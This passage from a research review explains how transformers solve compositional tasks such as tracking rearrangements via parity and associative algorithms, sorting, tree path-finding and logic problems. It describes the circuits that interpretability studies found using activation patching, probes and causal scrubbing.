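Here $a_i$ is the rearrangement at step *i*, $s_t$ is the combined effect of the first *t* steps, and $\epsilon$ is 1 for odd and 0 for even. This is the parity of a bit string with one bit per step. For example:

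| Step | Rearrangement | Order afterwards (start: ABC) | Parity of the step | Parity so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Swap the last two | BCA | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Move the first to the end | CAB | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Swap the first two | ACB | 1 | 1 |

The final parity is odd, which leaves three of the six possible orders: ACB, BAC and CBA. To choose between them, a network needs the order of the steps. If steps 1 and 2 changed places, the objects would be in the order CAB after both steps instead of BCA, but the parity would be the same. Zhang and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, that when there are at least three steps, parity is the only information about the result that a network can always compute from the steps without using their order.

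### Four possible algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas considered four ways in which a transformer might solve the task.

In the **sequential** approach, the network applies the rearrangements one at a time, as a person would, using one layer for each. A sequence of 100 steps would take about 100 layers, far more than these models have.

**Parallel.** The network computes the result in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for three objects because every rearrangement consists of *r* rotations (moving the first object to the end), with *r* equal to 0, 1 or 2, followed either by a swap of the first two objects or by nothing. A swap reverses the direction of all later rotations, so the total number of rotations is

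$$r_{\text{total}} = \sum_i (-1)^{\epsilon(s_{i-1})}\, r_i \pmod 3$$

In the example, step 2 is the same as two rotations and a swap, step 3 is one rotation, and the other steps have no rotations. The parity before step 2 is odd, so that step's rotations count as −2. The total is −2 + 1 = −1, which equals 2 modulo 3. Two rotations turn ABC into CAB. The overall parity is odd, so a final swap gives ACB.

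**Associative.** The network combines neighbouring steps into single rearrangements, then combines the results. In the example, the first layer combines steps 1 and 2 into "move the first to the end" and steps 3 and 4 into "swap the outer two". The second layer combines these two, taking ABC to BCA and then to ACB. The first layer can combine steps 3 and 4 without knowing where the objects are at that point, because it works out what the two steps do to any order. If $P_t^{l}$ is the combined rearrangement at position *t* after layer *l*, then

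$$P_t^{l} = P_{t-2^{l-1}}^{\,l-1} \cdot P_t^{\,l-1}$$

where the left factor comes first. As in Sanford and colleagues' method for chains of lookups, the number of steps covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. The saving from depth can be very large. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that the two-layer networks they study need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

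In the **parity-associative** algorithm, the network computes the parity of the whole sequence in a few early layers, as in the parallel algorithm. It works out the remaining information separately, by combining neighbouring steps.

To tell these algorithms apart, Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching and probes. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then, at one layer, restored the original activations at all positions up to a certain point, to find out how far the effect of the first step had moved. They trained the probes to read the final order and its parity at every layer. Each algorithm should leave a different pattern:

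| Algorithm | Where patching should find the effect of the first step | What probes should be able to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | One position further along after each layer | Results of sequences one step longer at each layer |
| Parallel | At the last position after a few layers | All results after a few layers |
| Associative | Twice as far along after each layer | Results of sequences twice as long at each layer |
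| Parity-associative | Parity at the last position after a few layers, the rest twice as far along after each layer | All parities after a few layers, complete results as in the associative algorithm |

The parity-associative algorithm should also produce a particular error when the changed sequence has the opposite parity. In the middle layers, the last position already holds the wrong parity, so restoring the earlier positions corrects the rest of the answer but not its parity.

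### What the models learned

The models showed either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the other two. Patching the middle layers of the parity-associative models produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected. Probes and patching always agreed on which algorithm a model used. A matching pattern can't prove that a model follows an algorithm exactly, but it rules out some alternatives.

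The attention heads provide further evidence. In the parity-associative models, some early heads attended mainly to odd rearrangements, which a network has to count to track parity. For three objects, the clearest such head gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. For five objects, the figure was 84%. In the associative models, no head exceeded 6%.

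Associative models improved on parity and order together, whereas parity-associative models learned the parity for all 100 steps before they learned the complete order. This early success is surprising because transformers trained on bit strings often fail to learn parity at all. One likely reason is that these models had to give an answer after every step, so they could learn from very short sequences first.

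Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. Associative models tended to stay accurate at greater lengths. In parity-associative models, accuracy on the order fell below 98% at a shorter length than accuracy on parity did. In one experiment that increased the training length in stages, all five GPT-2 models mastered sequences of 25 steps, but only the two associative ones could then generalise to 50.

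Models sometimes learned different algorithms even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

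Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence whether a model became associative or parity-associative by training it on another task first. Models that first learned to predict only the parity became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Models with random initial weights always became associative if they first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents where some rearrangements were more common than others. Training on documents where all rearrangements were equally likely had no effect.

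### Is parity to blame?

The parity-associative models still get the parity right at lengths where the complete answer is wrong, so the failure must be in the rest of the computation or in how the model combines it with the parity. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li suggests that models which use a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanism and then generalise worse.

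The steering experiments show that practice on parity can lead a model to adopt the parity-associative algorithm. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm causes worse generalisation, because Li, Guo and Andreas classified the models by comparing how accuracy on parity and on order changed with length. A model counted as parity-associative if its accuracy on order fell first.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* reports that transformers learn separate solutions for different lengths and share little between them. This may explain why both kinds of model fail on longer sequences, but it doesn't explain why one kind fails sooner.

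Separating the parity may also make the rest harder to combine. In parity-associative models trained on three objects, the final layers represent the six orders as a triangular prism. One direction separates odd from even, and the other two separate three pairs of orders. The pairs vary between models, but in one case each pair has the same object in last place. This is equivalent to knowing the number of rotations, *r*. When the network joins two stretches of the sequence, it needs

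$$r_{12} = r_1 + (-1)^{\epsilon_1}\, r_2 \pmod 3$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the parity of the first stretch. In the example, each half has *r* = 1 and the first half is even, so the total is 2 and B ends up last. If the first half were odd, the total would be 0 and C would end up last. The network therefore can't combine the values of *r* without the parities. Zhang and Li prove a general theorem about which kinds of partial information can be combined in this way. For three objects, it implies that only the parity and the complete order can.

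An associative network stores the complete rearrangement for each stretch, so it has all the necessary information in one place. A parity-associative network has to bring the parity back in at every stage. For a stretch in the middle of the sequence, it would also have to compare the parity before the stretch with the parity at its end. Another experiment by Li, Guo and Andreas is consistent with this explanation. They trained an early layer to represent either the parity alone or the parity together with the current rearrangement. Both versions produced parity-associative models, but adding the rearrangement typically improved generalisation.

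A network can compute parity first and still get the right answer. The parallel algorithm for three objects does so, and it works at any length. The problem may be that the models never learned a reliable way to use the parity in the next computation.

### Failure without the shortcut

The complete task may be hard to learn whether or not a network uses parity. Zhang and Li trained small transformers on sequences of 100 rearrangements and found that, beyond the first few steps, many could track only the parity. After five million training updates, a model tracking four objects was reliable for only 9 steps. From step 17 on, it got the parity right 99.7% of the time, but only 8.3% of those answers had the right order, the rate expected from guessing among the 12 orders with the right parity.

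Zhang and Li also trained transformers on five objects using only even rearrangements, so parity was always even and couldn't help predict the answer. Accuracy on long sequences was still no better than chance, which suggests that the parity shortcut wasn't the only thing preventing the networks from learning the full task. However, these networks had only four layers, in which the associative algorithm can cover only 16 steps. Parity could still prevent deeper networks from learning a better solution.

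Early reliance on parity is not always permanent, at least in recurrent networks. Three recurrent networks trained on all rearrangements of five objects first learned the parity, then progressively more detailed information. Two of them reached over 99% accuracy on the complete order. With a higher learning rate, the same kind of network stayed at the parity stage.

Zhang and Li examined whether the training signal could explain why networks learn parity but not the full order. When a network has learned parity but guesses the rest, examples with different correct orders can push its weights in opposite directions. In nine transformers that were still guessing, these pushes almost cancelled at step 40, leaving between 0.8% and 3.3% of their combined size. But changing the gradients didn't help the networks track longer sequences, so it remains unclear whether this cancellation keeps them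 from learning more.

Even when transformers write out their intermediate steps, tracking five objects is harder than parity. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that tracking took more training, depended more on the random starting point and generalised less well to longer sequences. The paper suggests this may be partly because each step takes more tokens to write. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) also finds that the task's structure affects how far written reasoning generalises, with transformers doing well on longer sequences of rotations but poorly when all rearrangements were possible.

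An architecture designed to combine neighbouring parts of a sequence may help. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) trained such a model on sequences of 4 to 18 rearrangements of five objects. The model's error rate remained very low on much longer sequences, while a standard GPT-2 model did worse. This suggests that the associative algorithm can work far beyond the training length if the network doesn't have to discover it.

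### Two ways to sort numbers

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found a similar split between networks on a task that doesn't involve parity. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort 16 different numbers. All the networks they compared sorted these lists perfectly, but some needed both attention layers, while others worked equally well without the second. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

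As with the swaps, the researchers could control which solution the networks learned, here by changing the scale of each layer's initial weights. When both layers started at a scale of 0.010, 26% of the networks used both attention layers. Increasing the second layer's scale to 0.013 raised that share to 100%, while increasing the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%.

The one-stage networks failed because they had trouble with numbers close together, such as 41, 42 and 43, which are rare in short lists but common in long ones drawn from the same range. When the task was to find only the smallest number, the networks that used one attention layer generalised better instead. On that task, the two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which also happens more often in long lists. With two heads per layer, even the one-stage networks could sort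 long lists.

These results support the finding that equally accurate networks can use different algorithms and generalise differently. They don't show that computing parity separately causes errors, since neither sorting algorithm computes a correct partial answer like parity. The explanation for the sorting failures also doesn't apply directly to the swaps, because each step in a random sequence of rearrangements has the same probabilities at any sequence length. Longer sequences have more steps to combine but no new kinds of step.

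## Studies that start from the whole task

Some networks track swaps by computing the parity first and the rest of the order later. A study of parity alone would not have predicted this, and researchers have to start from the whole task to discover such a process. If bottom-up research has identified the right building blocks, top-down studies should find the same mechanisms connected to each other. So far they have found similar mechanisms more often than identical ones, along with components that researchers studying single skills had not been looking for.

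### Finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a small network to find the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. Each tree had 16 numbered nodes. The prompt listed the 15 edges, each as an upper node followed by a lower node, and then gave the goal and the root. The network had six layers with one attention head each. It produced the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

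Choosing a branch at the root is hard because the right choice depends on nodes further down the tree. Going up from the goal is easier because each node below the root has only one node above it, so the network works backwards. For example, if the edges include R→A, A→B, B→G and R→C, and the goal is G, the network traces the path from G to B to A to R.

1. In layer 1, the head copies the upper node of each edge to the position of the lower node, so the G in "B G" now also carries B. The same head copies the goal, G, to the last position of the prompt.
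2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends in G and copies B.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in B and copies A.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge that ends in A and copies R. The climb has reached the root through A, so the network outputs A.

The layer-1 head works much like the previous-token head in the induction circuit. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb "deduction heads" and describe them as reversed induction heads. In the notation used earlier for the induction circuit, both kinds of head read the vector $e_B + r_A$, where $r_A$ is the marked copy of A at the position of B. They differ in which part they match and which part they copy:

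| | Matches | Copies | Completes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction head | $r_A$ | $e_B$ | "A B … A" with B |
| Deduction head | $e_B$ | $r_A$ | "A B … B" with A |

A head of this kind could also answer "Who loves tea?" when the name comes before "tea" in the text, which an ordinary induction head can't do.

To check this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used a strict form of activation patching called causal scrubbing. If the account is right, the head in layer $\ell$ contributes only the node that is $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. They therefore replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place, which should make no difference. They measured how much of the network's performance survived:

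$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

The three losses are those of the network after the replacement, a model that guesses at random, and the original network. A result of 1 means the replacement did not harm the network's performance. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1.

This method can climb at most five edges, because the first of the six layers prepares the edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using positions that no longer serve another purpose, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the last position has climbed from G through C to B, and a comma has climbed from B through E to A, the network can join the two pieces at B. Patching the register tokens after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges and hardly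 any on paths of five, but it clearly affected longer ones.

The parallel climbs start before the goal appears in the prompt, so their starting points can't depend on the goal. Each register token has one node from which it usually starts. If none of the pieces helps, the last two layers use a heuristic that favours branches with further branches below them. This is useful when the goal is far away, because a neighbouring leaf can't be on the path, but it doesn't distinguish between two branches that both continue.

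The five-edge limit applies to the method this network learned, not to every six-layer transformer. Sanford and colleagues' doubling method can follow 16 hops with six layers, more than any path in these trees requires. But doubling requires each position to look up its own predecessor. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the lowest edges first. In those prompts, the predecessor comes later in the text, where attention can't reach it. This may be why the register tokens in their examples are near the end of the list. The task also made the search easier than it would be in ordinary text, because each node had one token for when it was the upper end of an edge and another for when it was the lower end.

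### Four groups of heads for a logic problem

*A Implies B* reports that pretrained language models also solve logic problems with an orderly sequence of attention heads. In the problem quoted in the background section, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C. After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that begins "A is true" and ends with the value of C. Hong and colleagues studied how a model chooses the first word of the proof, here A. To choose correctly, the model must find the right rule and the right fact. Whenever the models failed a problem with "or", this word was already wrong.

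Hong and colleagues then asked about E instead of C, which changes the correct first word to D. By patching heads between the two prompts, they found 13 important heads among the 672 in Gemma-2-9B. These heads form four groups, which work in this order:

1. Four rule-locating heads use the C in the question to find the rule that ends in C. The clearest of them puts more than 85% of its attention there.
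2. Three mover heads carry the information about the rule to the last position, where the model has to answer.
3. Four fact-processing heads look from the last position to the relevant facts.
4. Two decision heads attend to the correct variable, A, in the list of facts.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the rule-locating heads use keys to locate a rule. They swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and pasted the keys of individual heads from the swapped prompt into the original run. If a head locates the rule by its key, it should now attend to the wrong rule and push the model towards that rule's answer. The rule-locating heads had the largest effects.

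To test whether the 13 heads are enough, Hong and colleagues let them process the original prompt while fixing every other head to its activations from the prompt about E. The table gives the model's preference for A over D, as a proportion of its normal preference. Negative numbers mean it prefers D.

| Heads that process the original prompt | Preference for the correct word |
| --- | --- |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
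| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except the mover heads | −0.40 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except the decision heads | −1.11 |
| None | −1.00 |

The test allowed the MLPs' outputs to change in response to the heads, so the 13 heads are sufficient only together with the MLPs. The result also concerns which fact the model cites. The model computes the truth value of C later, when the beginning of the proof is already in its input.

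The rule-locating heads perform a kind of associative recall, using C as a key. They attend to the C in the rule itself, whereas an induction head would attend to the token after it. This suits the task because the useful part of the rule, "A or B", comes before C. The mover heads are a clear example of routing. They have no counterpart in the basic recall task, where the key is already at the position where the model has to answer.

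Most of this circuit becomes active only when the model reaches the question. Tang and colleagues, and Oh and Demberg, found something similar with boxes, where language models work out the effect of most changes only after reaching the question. By contrast, the three-layer transformers that Hong and colleagues trained on the logic task had a partial answer by the second layer and separated the steps less neatly, although they were almost always right. A small network trained on a task may therefore be a poor guide to how a language model solves the same task.

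The larger Gemma-2-27B had the same four groups of heads, but some of its fact-processing heads affected the output directly rather than through the decision heads. It also had heads that responded to whether a rule contained "and" or "or". The researchers tested this model on both kinds of rule but the 9-billion-parameter model only on "or", so the additional heads may reflect the harder task as well as the model's size.

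### Eleven rules and a selected set of prompts

Chen and colleagues examined whether such an organisation extends to more kinds of logic, using 11 rules of propositional logic and four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is", and the model must answer "True" at once. Half or slightly more of the problems required two hops, so the model first had to derive the value of an intermediate variable.

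They replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with an average and recorded which layers mattered. The facts mattered mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. The order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text. Within each part, most of the effect came from the last token, such as the "False" in "B is False".

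Chen and colleagues also report a binding lookup in the middle layers. Patching the truth value in a fact had less and less effect in later layers, while patching a mention of the variable had more. They conclude that attention copies the truth value to the positions where it is used, and they compare this to binding IDs, but they did not test for an abstract index. Their main example also comes from prompts that put the expression before the facts, so the variables in the expression can't receive any information about the facts. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and negligible in Mistral-7B, so the evidence for this part of the account is weaker than for the order of the layers.

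On harder problems, the facts kept affecting the answer in late layers. The correlation between a rule's difficulty and this late effect was 0.45 on average. Models may need to return to the facts when they can't complete the reasoning in one pass through the expression, but this correlation doesn't establish that.

All of these findings describe successful reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with opposite answers, and Chen and colleagues analysed a pair only if the model got both versions right:

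| Model | Pairs with both answers right, facts first | Pairs with both answers right, expression first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 40.0% |

The selection is necessary for patching, which needs two runs with different and reliable answers. But it leaves out more than 60% of the problems for Llama-3.1-8B when the facts come first. A model that answered at random would get both versions right 25% of the time, so the remaining pairs may include many lucky guesses. We also can't tell whether the stages break down when the models fail, or the models go through the same stages and make a mistake in one.

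Chen and colleagues sorted attention heads into three roles: marking the boundaries between parts of the prompt, moving information within a part, and retrieving facts. In the Qwen3 models, removing heads with any of these roles reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads without a role. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing eight heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing 64, whichever role they had. In Mistral-7B, removing random heads also reduced accuracy seriously. All four models seem to go through the stages in the same order, but the division into head roles is well supported only for Qwen3.

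### Induction over abstract variables

Mechanisms that work with abstract variables are easier to identify in a task where the tokens are meaningless. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and the beginning of a third, all made of random words. The model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

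The proposed mechanism has three stages. Take "cat dog cat, sun sea", with one example instead of two.

1. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers compare the tokens within the example. At the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat" and pick up its place in the group rather than its identity. The token now counts as "A", the same as the first item.
2. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers work at the end of the prompt. They look at the last item of each example and predict that the next variable is A.
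3. Retrieval heads in later layers find the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished group, "sun", and raise its logit.

The difficulty is to show that the middle stage works with the variable A and not with the word "sun". The researchers used a pair of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons:

| | Prompt | Answer | Variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | cat dog cat, sun sea | sun | A |
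| Other prompt | dog cat cat, sea sun | sun | B |

The researchers pasted a head's output from the second run into the first. This patch should change nothing if the head carries the word "sun". If the head carries the variable B, the model should look up B in the original prompt and answer "sea", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching heads in early layers at the last item of each example pushed the model towards "sea", as did patching heads in middle layers at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same pattern but with "sun" and "sea" exchanged. A head that carries only the variable should have no effect in this test, and the heads that did have an effect were in later layers.

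The three kinds of head were also necessary. As the researchers removed the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In a control that removed the least important heads from the same layers, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost all heads. However, the patching and ablation experiments each used just 20 prompts, and the patching experiments included only prompts the model had answered correctly. The abstraction was also imperfect, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words.

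The model seems to apply the same principle in symbolic and ordinary induction but to use different heads for each. Across its heads, scores for the two kinds of induction were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13.

The scores for symbolic induction correlated much more strongly (0.82) with those for function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The researchers conclude that these are essentially the same heads. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because both scores measure how much a head affects the answer on the same ABA and ABB problems, while the score for ordinary induction comes from a repeated sequence of random tokens. If they are the same heads, that would help explain why removing function-vector heads harms learning from examples more than removing ordinary induction heads does.

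### Associative recall with an extra step

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generalized Associative Recall, a benchmark that makes associative recall harder. A model might read "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" and have to answer "animal". It must retrieve "dog" from the text and know that a dog is an animal. Other versions add a negation or ask whether a statement is true.

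GPT-4 averaged 71.5% on the benchmark, but its accuracy fell below 40% when both lookups needed outside knowledge and the sentence contained a negation. Ni and colleagues also report that the compositionality gap grew with model size in the Llama models of 2023 and 2024, including the Vicuna models based on them. They define the gap as average accuracy on simple subproblems divided by average accuracy on the hardest combined problems, not as the share of questions a model fails despite getting the parts right. This ratio can grow even while accuracy on the combined problems improves. For example, a small model that scores 50% on the subproblems and 25% on the combined problems would have a ratio of 2, while a larger one that scores 90% and 36% would have a ratio of 2.5.

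Ni and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits for eight tasks in Vicuna-33B, which has 3,120 attention heads. This method uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches without carrying out each one. They found that some parts of the circuits recurred across tasks, including ordinary induction heads, which supplied input to other heads but did not produce the answer themselves.

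The most unusual components are two True heads and two False heads. Suppose the text describes Steven as selfless and Sarah as slow, and the question is whether Steven is altruistic. Earlier heads bring together the person-trait pair in the question and the pair in the text. The True heads respond if the two pairs match, while the False heads respond if the trait in the question belongs with a different person. MLPs in later layers then turn these signals into "Yes" or "No".

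When Ni and colleagues activated the heads for the correct answer and switched off the opposite ones, average accuracy on three tasks rose by 17% in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, 14% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 6% in the largest. This shows that the heads influence the answer, but the method can't be used to improve the models because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which heads to activate. The heads also carry useful information outside the benchmark. A small classifier given only the activity of these four heads told true statements from false ones with about 86% accuracy on one existing dataset, and entailment from contradiction with about 87% on another.

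Ni and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on composition, using hard problems on which some heads in the circuit attended too little to the right tokens. They replaced these heads' attention with the closest match to the desired pattern from any other head in the model, and accuracy improved. They conclude that the model can attend to the right tokens but sometimes does so in heads that don't feed into the circuit, which would be a failure of routing. But with more than 3,000 heads to choose from, some would match the desired pattern by chance. A control with arbitrary target patterns would show how much of the improvement depends on attention the model had formed for the task.

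### Algebra with letters that change their meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Algebra* that a single head can have several functions. They trained a four-layer transformer on equations such as "kc = f", in which the letters stood for elements of a group. A group is a set, such as the hours on a clock, with an operation that behaves in some ways like addition. The letters' meanings changed with every sequence, so the network had to use the earlier equations in a sequence to solve a new one.

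One head in the last layer did nearly all the copying. If "kc = f" had appeared before, it attended to f and raised f's logit. If only "ck = f" had appeared, it copied f from there, which gives the right answer in groups where order doesn't matter. It also helped when one of the two letters was the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as zero does in addition. Another head raised the logits of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowered the identity's logit, so the model predicted the other letter. A researcher who studied only copying would have described the copying head accurately but incompletely.

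The network also learned to find answers by elimination. Suppose a group has three elements, with aa = b and ac = a. Combining a with different elements always gives different results, so ab can be neither b nor a and must be c. Todd and colleagues found one subspace of the activations for the candidate letters, which are those in the group, and another for the letters to rule out. By patching each subspace separately, they could make the network combine the candidate letters from one sequence with the ruled-out letters from another.

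These methods are quite different from the waves in the network that Exoo and colleagues trained on sums with variables. In that network, each number always had the same token, so a lookup could supply it to a fixed adder, whereas no token here had a fixed value that an adder could use. How a network does arithmetic therefore depends on whether its symbols have fixed values, and an explanation of modular addition in one setting need not apply in another.

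The network did worst on problems that required chaining equations together. It scored between 92% and 100% on test sets for copying, identity and elimination, but only 60% on problems that it could solve by combining several earlier equations, and 57% when the sequence was longer. Chaining was also the last ability to improve during training. All the equations the network needed were in the text, so its difficulty was in combining them.

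### Is there an intermediate value at all?

A top-down study may also find that a network skips a step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested language models on 18 tasks of the form $g(f(x))$, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. They used the logit lens to check whether the intermediate result, $f(x)$, became readable in the middle layers.

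In Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, whether an intermediate result appeared depended on the task. When the model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the opposite appeared before the translation. When it had to give the year in which a film's director was born, the director usually did not appear, even when the model answered correctly. Whether an intermediate result appeared was only weakly related to accuracy.

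The geometry of the task best predicted whether the model computed the final answer directly. The model tended to do so when adding one fixed vector to the representation of $x$ came close to the representation of the answer. This relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. The logit lens can miss values that the model stores in another form, but a second way of reading the activations gave similar results, and interventions supported the distinction between direct and indirect computation.

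Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that the compositionality gap, in its usual sense, shrank with model size. It was 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ni and colleagues found a different trend, but the two studies used different measures, tasks and models, so they don't settle how scale affects composition in general.

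A model can reason in two steps and use a shortcut within the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They mapped the computation as a graph of features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning. One route went from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate value. The graph also contained a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

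### What the two directions have contributed

The studies differ in how closely their mechanisms resemble those from research on single skills:

| Task | Known mechanism that reappears | How it differs | What else the task needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paths in a tree | Induction circuit | Runs backwards, once per layer | Parallel climbs and a way to join them |
| Two rules, three facts | Lookup by key | Attends to the key itself | Mover and decision heads |
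| ABA and ABB patterns | Induction | Uses variables, in different heads | Heads that create variables and look up their values |
| Generalized Associative Recall | Induction heads | Little changed, but feed other heads | True and False heads |
| Algebra with changing letters | Copying head | Also helps with identity elements | Sets of possible and excluded answers |

Much of the middle column would have been hard to describe without the earlier work. Brinkmann and colleagues could define a deduction head in one line because Elhage and colleagues had already explained the induction head. The search for symbolic induction heads began with a hypothesis based on ordinary induction, which the patching experiments were designed to test. Bottom-up research gave researchers working top-down specific mechanisms to look for and a standard for judging whether what they found was new.

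The last column is the main contribution of the top-down studies. None of the three single skills includes moving a result to the position where it is used, joining partial results or comparing a claim with the text. Researchers could now study each of these operations separately, with the same small networks and made-up tasks as for recall. Parity is absent from the table because none of these tasks depends on it, so the tasks can't show how a language model would combine parity with binding and recall.

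Sun and Toneva (2026) note that several circuits can fit one algorithm, so the components in the table may not be the only ones that fit the evidence. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads, each of which can find the right fact on its own. If researchers keep the first group and freeze everything else, the answer stays right, so that group seems to be the circuit, but the same test would succeed for the second group. If they remove either group alone, the other makes up for the loss, so neither seems necessary. A search that patches one head at a time could therefore miss both.

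The experiments in *A Implies B* don't fully exclude the possibility that other heads could replace those in the circuit. Removing any of the four groups destroyed the model's preference for the right word, but all heads outside the circuit were frozen, so a backup group couldn't have helped. The patches to individual heads show that the model uses the heads in the circuit, but it may also have alternatives. Bottom-up studies have the same problem, though it is easier to manage in a network with one head per layer, where there are few alternatives to test.

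Some tests rule out more explanations than others. Many mechanisms could produce the right answer, but few would make a model answer "sea" after a particular patch when both prompts call for "sun". Causal scrubbing is also demanding, because it replaces activations across many inputs and requires the model's performance to hold up. In the tree study, it supported the account of short paths and showed that the account failed in the last two layers on long paths.

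Most of these studies explain how models succeed. Chen and colleagues and the study of ABA patterns excluded wrong answers, and Ni and colleagues looked for circuits in tasks that Vicuna-33B could solve. The compositionality gap consists of failures, so circuits from successful runs can only suggest where to look for its cause. To test for the cause directly, researchers could take questions whose parts the model answers correctly and compare those it gets right as a whole with those it gets wrong. They could then patch one stage at a time from the successful runs into the failed ones. If a single patch restored the correct answer, it would show at which stage the combination had failed.
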